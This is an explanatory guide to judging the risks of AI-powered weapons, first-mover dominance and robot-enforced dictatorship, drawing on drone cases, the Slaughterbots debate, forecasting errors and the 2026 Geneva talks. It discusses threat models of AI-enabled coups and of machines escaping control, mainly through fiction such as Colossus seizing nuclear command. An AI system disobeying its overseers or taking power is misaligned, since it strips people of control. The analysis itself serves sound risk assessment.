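# AI-Powered Weapons, World Dominance and Robotic Dictatorship: How to Assess the Risks

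## The weapons, the two feared outcomes and the steps of an assessment

An AI-powered weapon is a physical or cyber weapon in which an AI system finds, selects or attacks targets, or helps people to do so. Examples range from a drone whose camera software outlines a truck for its pilot to a munition that searches for trucks without human supervision. Armies already use some of these weapons. States have debated rules for them for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers. These debates are mostly about the people a particular weapon may wrongly kill. Two larger fears concern power. One is that the first state or group to pull far ahead in such weapons could dominate the rest of the world. The other is that a ruler with robot soldiers and police would no longer need human ones to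 obey.

### The weapons

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, steers, picks the target and triggers the attack. The drone depends on its radio link, so defenders try to jam the link.

One remedy for a lost data link is to automate the end of the flight. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Operators flew earlier versions by hand for most of a mission. They gave up control only for the final dive, when the munition could keep pursuing the target they had selected even if the link failed, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

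A weapon does not move into a different category because it flies itself for longer. In February 2026 the US military used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that flies itself to a target and explodes on impact, against Iran. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), from the Singapore institute RSIS, cited this as a sign that the challenges of autonomous weapons are far from theoretical. But a drone can fly itself a long way to coordinates that a planner typed in without choosing what to hit.

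The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, adopted in January 2023 and quoted by DefenseScoop in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a supervisor can override. Ukrainian intelligence put the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, in this class. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that users of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

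The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the UN expert group that works on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. For example, a commander could limit the weapon to battle tanks in a particular valley for the next forty minutes, then leave it to find and attack them. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for a definition, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The Turkish outlet A News reported that the states' review conference in November gave the experts two more years and left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

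Some autonomous weapons do not need AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by detecting the signals they emit. It is much harder to tell a soldier from a farmer using sensors, and AI matters most for tasks like this.

The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a particular formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the Pentagon's wording does not settle whether a person has selected those targets. A weapon's hardware does not settle how autonomous it is in use either. Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator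 still makes the final call on each attack. That limit is partly a rule, and a government can change a rule much faster than it can build a fleet. An assessor should therefore record both what a weapon can do alone and what its users currently let it do alone.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon attacked on its own. Analysts still disagree over whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones did so in Libya's civil war, and the manufacturer disputes that they did.

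Many writers classify weapons by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if they watch and can step in. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the American policy in force before 2023 did not require a human in the loop, as readers sometimes assume, and never used the phrase. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats have defended as deliberately loose because the right level varies with the situation.

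A swarm is many drones or robots that coordinate with one another instead of each being steered by a person. Swarming reduces the number of people a force needs, but either people or machines may select the targets. Flying a thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes about a thousand pilots, whereas Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under one operator, who may still approve every strike. Needing fewer people matters for both feared outcomes, because a small state or a hated ruler has few people to call on. More speculatively, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. The calculation covers only volume, not how such drones would travel, find anyone or stay charged.

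Cyber agents need a separate argument. A cyber agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of operations on computers towards a goal someone has set, such as breaking into a network and disabling it. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". This exempts such systems from one approval procedure. It does not show that they are harmless, and its wording implies that they can be autonomous.

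For an assessment of strategic risk, there are better grounds for including offensive agents than for leaving them out. Once activated, an offensive agent can select a machine and attack it without further approval, and the same test applies to a drone. A weapon also need not cause physical destruction, since the same 2012 directive allows autonomous weapons to make some kinds of electronic attack on equipment. An attack that disables a rival's radars or command network may help a power seeking dominance more than a large number of drones would. An agent that only reads reports and suggests plans to a commander is harder to classify. It is not an autonomous weapon, but it helps people find targets, so it counts as an AI-powered weapon once its output is used in an attack.

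### The two outcomes

Dominance by a first mover is an outcome between states. A first mover is the state or group that gains a powerful military capability before its rivals. The fear is that its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. That lead need not come from drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than a decade. Robots could then take over factory work, including building more robots, and output might double every few years or even every few months. If authoritarian countries grew faster in such a period, because they reinvest more and care less about environmental rules, power could shift away from democracies, "perhaps decisively". Each of these steps is a forecast. The obstacles to this outcome are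 mostly foreign, such as rival armies, nuclear arsenals and the speed at which others copy the technology.

Robotic authoritarian control is rule over a population enforced mainly by machines, so that the ruler does not depend on the consent of human soldiers and police. Those people can refuse to fire, stay in barracks or change sides, and a ruler who loses enough of them falls. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from the battlefield to police and other security forces. Human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort, would probably forbid their use there. Such use would not by itself amount to robotic control, because a police force can own some armed robots and still depend on thousands of officers. Robotic control begins only where the officers' refusal would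 no longer matter.

The two outcomes also depend on different weapons. A state that wants to overpower other states mainly needs to defeat ships, missiles, radars and networks, while a ruler who wants to hold down a population needs machines that recognise people and use force on them. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These rules, if states adopted and obeyed them, would hinder robotic control far more than they would hinder first-mover dominance.

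If the dictator of a country of ten million people replaces his riot police with machines, his citizens may lose their last means of removing him. This would be robotic control without dominance, because the neighbouring states would have lost nothing. The outcome would be different after an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group relies on AI systems in place of human supporters, in the country that leads the world in AI. The plotters would hold the means of controlling their own population and also a lead over every other state. MacAskill and Moorhouse include "*human* takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a single item on their list of challenges. The phrase covers both cases, which suits a list of things to prepare for but is too broad for an estimate.

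### Severity, likelihood and dates

A household leaves for two weeks in January and worries about a burst pipe. Say there is a 20 per cent chance of hard frost while they are away, and a 10 per cent chance that a pipe bursts if the frost comes. That second figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. If pipes burst only in hard frost, the likelihood of a burst during the trip is the product:

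P(burst) = P(frost) × P(burst | frost) = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The upright bar means "given". The two per cent estimate is for one trip. Over ten such trips, with the same odds each time and no connection between them, the chance of at least one burst is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The house is the same in both estimates, and only the time horizon, the period that an estimate covers, has changed.

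Severity is how much harm an outcome would do if it happened. A burst pipe, for example, could do anything from wetting a carpet to ruining a ceiling. Severity and likelihood can change separately. Leaving the heating on makes a burst less likely, while shutting off the water at the main mostly limits the damage. For the outcomes assessed here, severity has four parts: how many people die, how many are affected, how long the outcome lasts and how far it can be reversed.

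Conditional figures are the easiest to misread. If the chance of frost is one in five, someone who hears "ten per cent if the frost comes" and repeats "ten per cent" has overstated the danger by a factor of five. The same mistake is easy to make with claims about AI, because so many of them depend on a condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about shifts of power, for example, assumes that AI first becomes able to do the work of human researchers. Anyone who uses a probability from that kind of argument has to multiply it by the probability of the condition.

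The coup in the leading AI power counts as both outcomes, so simply adding their probabilities would count it twice. If an assessor put the chance of dominance at 3 per cent, robotic control at 5 per cent and both occurring at 2 per cent (invented numbers), the chance of at least one would be 3 + 5 − 2 = 6 per cent.

### Why "how worried should we be?" has no answer yet

The date when autonomous weapons arrived depends on how they are defined. By the Pentagon's technical definition, they arguably arrived in the early 1990s with the Harpy. If the term means weapons that use AI to pick their targets, the date might be February 2025, with the V2U. If it means offensive weapons that the United States openly fields without human target selection, there is no public report of one.

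The larger question has the same fault, because it doesn't specify an outcome, a threshold or a date. The outcome matters because dominance abroad and robot police at home require different evidence. The threshold matters because people set it at different levels. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources can meet that standard, and so can a global tyranny that a revolution might, with great luck, still overthrow. A reader who reserves the word "catastrophe" for permanent rule over the whole world would exclude both. The date matters too, since changing it was enough to move the estimate for the pipe from 2 per cent to 18 per cent. One person may say 1 per cent and another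 30 per cent because the first means world rule by 2030 and the second means armed robots firing on a crowd somewhere by 2050.

### The steps, in order

Severity comes before likelihood in the list because a terrible outcome can seem more likely than it is. An assessor who has already graded the harm can more easily keep its severity from affecting the estimate of likelihood.

1. Write the scenario as a claim that could turn out false, with its outcome, threshold and date.
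2. Establish what the weapons do now, and keep battlefield use apart from prototypes and sales talk.
3. Ask whether a lead in AI could become power over every rival, including rivals with nuclear weapons.
4. Ask what those rivals would do while the leader was still pulling ahead.
5. Ask which jobs machines would have to take over before a refusal by soldiers, police and technicians stopped mattering to a ruler.
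6. Grade the severity of each outcome by deaths, people affected, duration and reversibility.
7. Estimate likelihood by two routes, from how often comparable events have happened and from a chain of conditional probabilities.
8. Compare the result with the forecasts of experts and of people with a record of accurate prediction, and check how far that record reaches.
9. Give separate estimates for the short, medium and long term, each with a range.
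10. State what the evidence supports for each risk, and which new facts would change the estimate.

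## Turning a story about killer robots into a claim that can be tested

Most people encountered killer robots in fiction long before they read about a real weapon. A story is a poor basis for an estimate because its author chose the ending, but an assessor can still ask who controls the machines, what they can do and which step the author skipped. The skipped step deserves the most attention, since an author can ignore a difficulty that a real army or ruler would have to solve.

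| Story | Who controls the machines | What the machines can do | What the plot skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.*, a play by Karel Čapek (1920) | A manufacturer and its customers, including governments, until the robots revolt | Any human job, including a soldier's, at very low cost | How robots with many different owners come to act together and win a war that happens mostly offstage |
| "With Folded Hands", a story by Jack Williamson (1947) | Nobody. A central machine on another planet follows a fixed order to protect people | Housework, policing and surgery, all directed from one place | Why governments let them take over while there were still few of them |
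| "Second Variety", a story by Philip K. Dick (1953) | One side in a war with the Soviet Union, and later nobody | Hunt people, while underground factories build and redesign them | Where the factories get materials, energy and new designs in a ruined country |
| *Colossus*, a novel by D. F. Jones (1966) | The American president, until he gives a computer control of the nuclear missiles | Judge threats, launch missiles and bargain with governments | Why nobody kept a way to switch the computer off |
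| *Slaughterbots*, a short film (2017) | Whoever buys them, and later unknown attackers | Palm-sized drones find chosen people and kill them with a small explosive charge | How the attackers get so many drones, and why every defence fails |

### Machines that rule, and people who rule through machines

Colossus rules by threatening to fire missiles at anyone who disobeys. Williamson's humanoids rule by offering free service in return for people's property and operating on the brains of those who stay unhappy. In both stories, the machines do things their makers never approved. To judge whether that could happen, an assessor needs evidence about how reliably AI systems follow instructions.

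First-mover dominance and robotic authoritarian control don't require machines to disobey. A person or a small group gives the orders, and the machines carry them out. In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, people use obedient robots against other people before the robots revolt. Workers smash the robots that have taken their jobs, other people arm robots against the workers, and governments then turn robots into soldiers.

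*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (Breaking Defense, 2019) warns in its subtitle about robots that obey the wrong human. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped make *Slaughterbots* partly to shift public debate towards that danger. News outlets kept illustrating articles about autonomous weapons with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Russell (2022) recalls that this led people to fear that Skynet, the films' computer network, would become conscious and hate humans, which he says was never a real problem. But a machine could prevent war by means nobody authorised, as Colossus does, without being conscious or hating anyone. Machine disobedience therefore needs a separate claim. It is also a danger to dictators, because they cannot use a police force that ignores orders.

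### Fiction as false evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can treat a story as evidence without believing it. Nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of their nuclear war. Yet when he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treat the film as a historical case rather than a prophecy, as if the war had happened on some other planet.

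No government is known to have given a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons, so someone who cites *Colossus* as a precedent for that danger has no known cases to point to. The danger may still be real, but the argument for it needs other evidence, such as how governments set up their launch systems.

Authors also choose plots that people will enjoy. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, although this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Authors have to commit to one version of events, while forecasters have to consider several and how likely each one is. Yudkowsky parodies a story written more like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

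Each uncertain detail in a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten details, and each could have gone one of two equally likely ways, it is one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plots. Someone who starts by asking whether this plot will come true has singled it out from 1,023 others, usually because a scriptwriter had already written it.

### Why a detailed scenario seems likelier

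The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of one of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

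The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To check, the psychologists asked 119 other students to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way. Of these students, 82 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

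In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high guesses, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though the combination includes the suspension.

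In the forecasters' defence, each saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. But if so, their estimate for a break by any route should also have risen, to at least 0.47 per cent. The same applies to someone who watches *Slaughterbots* and finds its attack on Congress plausible. If the film has taught them something, they should raise their estimate for drone attacks on civilians in general, which must be at least as high as their estimate for the film's version.

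Motives can have the same effect as extra events. In another experiment, two groups of students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by probability. On average, one group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" slightly higher than the other group ranked "killed one of his employees", although the shorter statement would be true whatever his motive was. Stories about coups are full of ambitious generals and frightened presidents, and each of their motives makes the plot easier to follow but less probable.

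Breaking Defense describes a scenario in which one in every thousand shipping containers from China is full of small drones. The day before China invades Taiwan, the drones use stolen personnel records to find the homes of American federal employees, and explode in the face of the first person to step outside. However convincing this sounds, it requires secret mass production, undetected shipment, accurate addresses and a war on a particular day. The broader claim that a state attacks another country's officials with smuggled drones requires far less, and is at least as probable.

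The wording of a question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When they asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. The share fell to 11 per cent among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. An assessor can do the same by imagining 100 futures, estimating in how many a ruler has a large robot police force, and only then estimating in how many of those the human police no longer matter.

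### What stories are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on an estimate, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability. A plot usually follows a plan whose steps all succeed. People tend to overestimate how likely that is compared with failure, which can happen in many ways that each look unlikely.

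Armed forces commission fiction to find what their planners have missed. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced that it would recruit science-fiction writers for a "Red Team" to imagine future threats. Older stories also describe possible mechanisms. Williamson's humanoids take over mostly by being useful, so an assessor who watches only for violent seizures of power would notice them too late. In *Colossus*, the president deliberately gives up control because a deterrent that nobody can interfere with seems more reliable, and a real government might be tempted to do the same. In *Slaughterbots*, nobody knows who sent the drones, so there is no clear target for retaliation.

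Yudkowsky also complains that other people's fiction stops readers from using their own imagination. This is a good reason not to begin every discussion with *The Terminator*. The complaint applies less to a story that planners commission because they suspect a gap in their thinking. Either kind of story can suggest a mechanism to investigate, but it can't show how often that mechanism would operate.

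### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots* at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates the drone to an audience. In the other, unknown attackers kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

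In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an opinion piece for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Paul Scharre granted that the film worked as propaganda but called it "very much science fiction". Scharre is a former Army Ranger who works at the Washington think tank CNAS. He did not dispute that the basic technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece against a ban, quotes the four assumptions that he did dispute:

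- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against the drones exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply. They mainly argued that an autonomous weapon does not need its own human supervisor, so a few people can launch as many as they can get. In their view, this makes such weapons potential weapons of mass destruction.

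The two sides disagreed most plainly about defences. Scharre listed ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and said that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The reply cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. It said that British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, even though the British had strong reasons to improve them. Both arguments could be right, because chicken wire protects a window, while the reply questioned whether anyone could quickly develop cheap defences for a whole city. In that case, officials behind good screens would be fairly safe, but people in the street would not.

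Russell also argues that an autonomous weapon which works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, because it could send three instead of one. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. This calculation works for random faults, but a net or a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the other two.

The reply's evidence on production was the Switchblade, which was already in mass production, and a 2016 test in which three American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a group. The test drones were unarmed, and the Switchblade then needed a radio link to its operator. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a working prototype was already feasible and that the remaining barrier was mass production, which he hoped a treaty with inspections would prevent. Lawfare, a national security site, published an argument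 that such drones would be easy to mass-produce. Scharre agreed that nobody could stop terrorists from building crude versions. The open question was whether states would make huge numbers of them and then lose control.

The reply's evidence on that question is weaker. It estimated that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about two billion dollars could probably have bought millions of them if they were available on the black market. Scharre doubted that they would be. Russell's favourite precedent, President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, also supports Scharre's view. Nixon renounced them after becoming convinced that they would ultimately reduce American security. If governments came to think the same way about micro-drones, they would have a selfish reason not to mass-produce them.

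Events since 2022 support parts of both arguments. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of small drones, which fits the reply's forecast of an arms race, although human pilots still steer most of them. Both armies also jam drones, shoot at them and hang nets over roads, so Scharre was right that simple countermeasures would spread, though many drones still get through. Russian pilots have used drones to hunt civilians in Kherson, which supports the reply's warning that people can attack civilians with weapons designed for use against soldiers. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at their bases. The operation showed that smuggling can work, but a state security service ran it and used about as many pilots as drones.

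The ambassador's forecast looks wrong if Ukrainian intelligence is right that the V2U picks its own targets, since Russia deployed it a little over seven years after he spoke. But the V2U is larger than the palm-sized killer drones in the film. The forum post *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* argues that the necessary technology is already at the front, since armies fly fist-sized drones and have weapons that can track people. But its fist-sized examples are reconnaissance drones, and its example of a weapon that can track people is the V2U, a separate machine. No publicly confirmed attack has used thousands of autonomous drones under one operator, and no terrorist group has carried out a massacre like those in the film.

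### A template for claims

Russell recalls that in about 2015 some robotics colleagues expected autonomous weapons within "18 months, tops". Neither their forecast nor the ambassador's can be tested, because neither includes a definition of an autonomous weapon. A testable claim needs six parts.

| Part | What the claim has to specify |
|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it |
| Capability | What the weapons do, and what people still do |
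| Action | What the actor does with the weapons, and to whom |
| Threshold | How large the event must be to count |
| Date | When time runs out |
| Sign | What public evidence would show that it had happened |

With invented numbers for the threshold and the date, *Slaughterbots* might become:

> By 31 December 2030, a state or other group will kill at least 100 civilians within 24 hours, away from any battlefield, in a coordinated attack by at least 100 weapons that select and attack people without further human action. The claim counts as true if a UN body publishes an investigation by the end of 2031 that reaches that conclusion.

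The rewritten claim leaves out the drones' size, the face recognition and the attack on Congress, because each would make the claim less probable without making the event much worse. It also specifies a number of deaths, a deadline and what would count as proof, none of which are in the film.

The threshold is a compromise between a safe prediction and an extreme one. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation may be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, "an autonomous drone will kill a civilian somewhere" is a safe prediction but of very little use to a government. "A swarm will kill half a city", which is closer to the film's sales pitch, would exclude attacks that could bring down a government.

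Choosing the sign that would confirm the claim is harder. A 2021 UN report described Kargu-2 drones hunting down retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish whether the drones had acted on their own. If a future attack were equally unclear, the claim above would count as false. An assessor should therefore report the result as "not shown" rather than say that the event did not happen.

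If the actor changes, the claim may be about a different fear. A claim that a government will attack its own citizens is about repression, which is not yet robotic authoritarian control. A claim about robotic control would need a threshold, such as a ruler staying in power for a year after most soldiers and police refuse his orders. For first-mover dominance, the threshold might be that every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, gives up its armed forces when the first mover demands it.

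## What AI weapons can do in late 2026

A claim with a threshold and a date is useful only if someone can check it. Checking is hard in war because armies hide how they use their weapons, and manufacturers describe their weapons in order to sell them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Rules of use, purchases and a government's legal position | Governments conceal their own methods and may exaggerate their enemies' |
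| Field investigation | Where an attack happened and what hardware lay in the wreckage | Wreckage rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the target |
| Maker's claim | What a product is meant to do | The maker chooses the test conditions and wants to sell the product |

A statement deserves more weight when it embarrasses whoever makes it. For example, an army's admission that its own drone chose the wrong target is more believable than an accusation that an enemy's drone did.

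An assessor should also count original reports rather than copies. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* are in three languages, but all retell one Guardian article. If that article contains a mistake, all three probably repeat it.

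### Drones that lose their radio link

A small attack drone is most likely to lose its link to the pilot in the last seconds of its flight. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the defender's jammer is often close to the target. Drone makers in Ukraine deal with this by using terminal guidance, the same kind of automated final dive that the Switchblade makes. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed. The software then looks for the same shape in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre.

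In such an attack, the pilot finds and identifies the target and decides to hit it, and the software then tracks the target and steers the drone. The Pentagon's definition makes this a semi-autonomous weapon. Outsiders don't know how often the software switches to the wrong target, for example when a truck it is following passes behind a bus, and they have no reliable count of the drones that carry it. Both armies use such software, which suggests that a first mover would struggle to keep a lead in drones.

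If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the V2U goes further and looks for targets that no pilot has marked. Ukraine can take crashed V2Us apart, so its account of the hardware is fairly credible. But a processor from a wreck can't show which target the drone chose in a particular attack, and Ukraine may be biased when describing an enemy's weapon.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, militaries used AI at an earlier stage, to find targets that people then attacked with bombs and missiles. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described a program called Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The program rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli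 army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence.

If the officers are right, Lavender proposed people to kill and a person approved each one, which would make it part of an AI-powered weapon but not an autonomous one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also distinguishes systems that help people identify targets from weapons that attack without further approval. But someone who approves a name in 20 seconds has little chance to find a mistake, so human approval can be weak evidence of human control. Nobody outside the army knows how many names the officers rejected.

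Less is public about the 2026 war with Iran. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, reports that Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes on Gaza and Iran. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long people considered each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared the list weeks earlier. The public record doesn't include how many targets the software proposed or how often a person rejected one.

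### The Kargu-2 report from Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that the first attack by autonomous drones might already have happened in Libya, according to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*, published later that year. This is the best-known claim of a weapon selecting human targets on its own, and one of the least certain. The attack would have taken place in 2020, when forces allied to the Libyan government pursued retreating troops. The panel wrote that the Kargu-2 and similar weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

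This describes how someone had set up the drones. The panel did not trace any particular death to a drone that had picked its own target. People evidently sent the drones, but it is unknown whether an operator also confirmed each attack, as the maker says the Kargu-2 requires. The panel's report is good evidence that the weapon was there, because it is a field investigation by a body with no financial interest in drones, but it is poor evidence of what the software did.

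### Are autonomous weapons already in use?

The ICRC says autonomous weapons "are already a reality". WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a November 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as "still controlled remotely by humans". It adds that some experts think weapons that choose targets and decide to kill are only months away. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites the German news agency DPA as saying there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists say that in a few cases combatants have deployed armed drones that can strike independently, but that nobody has deployed them widely.

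Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that don't use AI or cause casualties, so it includes even a Harpy that dives on a radar. The press accounts are about "fully autonomous" weapons that kill people, a much smaller group.

People also disagree about whether "autonomous" describes a weapon or the way someone uses it. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under the American definition, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, however, the chair of the UN expert group recorded that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone with an automatic mode might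 count as autonomous even if an army nearly always flies it by hand.

Even with better definitions, we couldn't tell from public evidence whether any drones in Ukraine have attacked people whom no pilot selected. A News points out that the available information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can leave the same crater, so DPA's "no evidence" is less reassuring than it sounds. On present evidence, weapons that can select their own targets exist, armies have probably used some of them, and people still steer or approve the great majority of drone attacks. No public record proves that a machine has chosen a particular person and killed them.

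### Cyber weapons

Investigators can often learn more about a cyber weapon than about a drone because they can analyze its code. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Its code showed that it searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and was designed to leave other machines unharmed. It could attack without further orders from its makers, but like the Harpy, it selected its targets using fixed rules, without AI.

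An AI agent used as a cyberweapon could change its plan when it met a defence its makers had not foreseen. This would make it more useful but harder to investigate. Investigators could learn what Stuxnet would attack by reading its code, but an agent's choices depend partly on the network it finds, so investigators would need a log of its actions as well as its code.

### Ground robots and humanoids

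Ground robots are well behind drones. Ukraine uses them in battle, but they "remain firmly under human control", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements*. They mostly carry supplies or bring back the wounded, and remote operators fire the guns on the armed ones. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply about 15,000 ground robots in 2025, but that figure does not show how many reached the front, were armed or survived.

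Armies and police forces use very few humanoid robots. Foundation, the American start-up that makes the Phantom humanoid, says it sent two to Ukraine for a trial in early 2026. Police in some Chinese cities have patrolled with unarmed humanoids. No army or police force is publicly known to field armed humanoids in significant numbers. A ruler who wanted to replace his riot police in 2026 could buy plenty of drones and cameras, but no machine that does an officer's whole job.

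### The text of 4 September

Diplomats in Geneva were meanwhile trying to agree on rules. Since 2024, the CCW's expert group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It had to agree on elements of an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had stopped the clock to let the last session continue into the night, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to Saturday.

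A week later, In den Bosch summarised the text at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text, which is not binding, defines the weapons and affirms that existing humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war, applies to them. It requires "control and human judgment" to make sure that attacks comply with the law. It also lists ways to reduce risks at every stage from design to use and deals with who is responsible.

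The experts worked on the definition for years, and small changes in wording affected which weapons it covered. Their November 2024 draft covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 required a weapon to identify, select and engage. A weapon that only chooses among targets people have already identified fits the older wording but arguably not the newer one.

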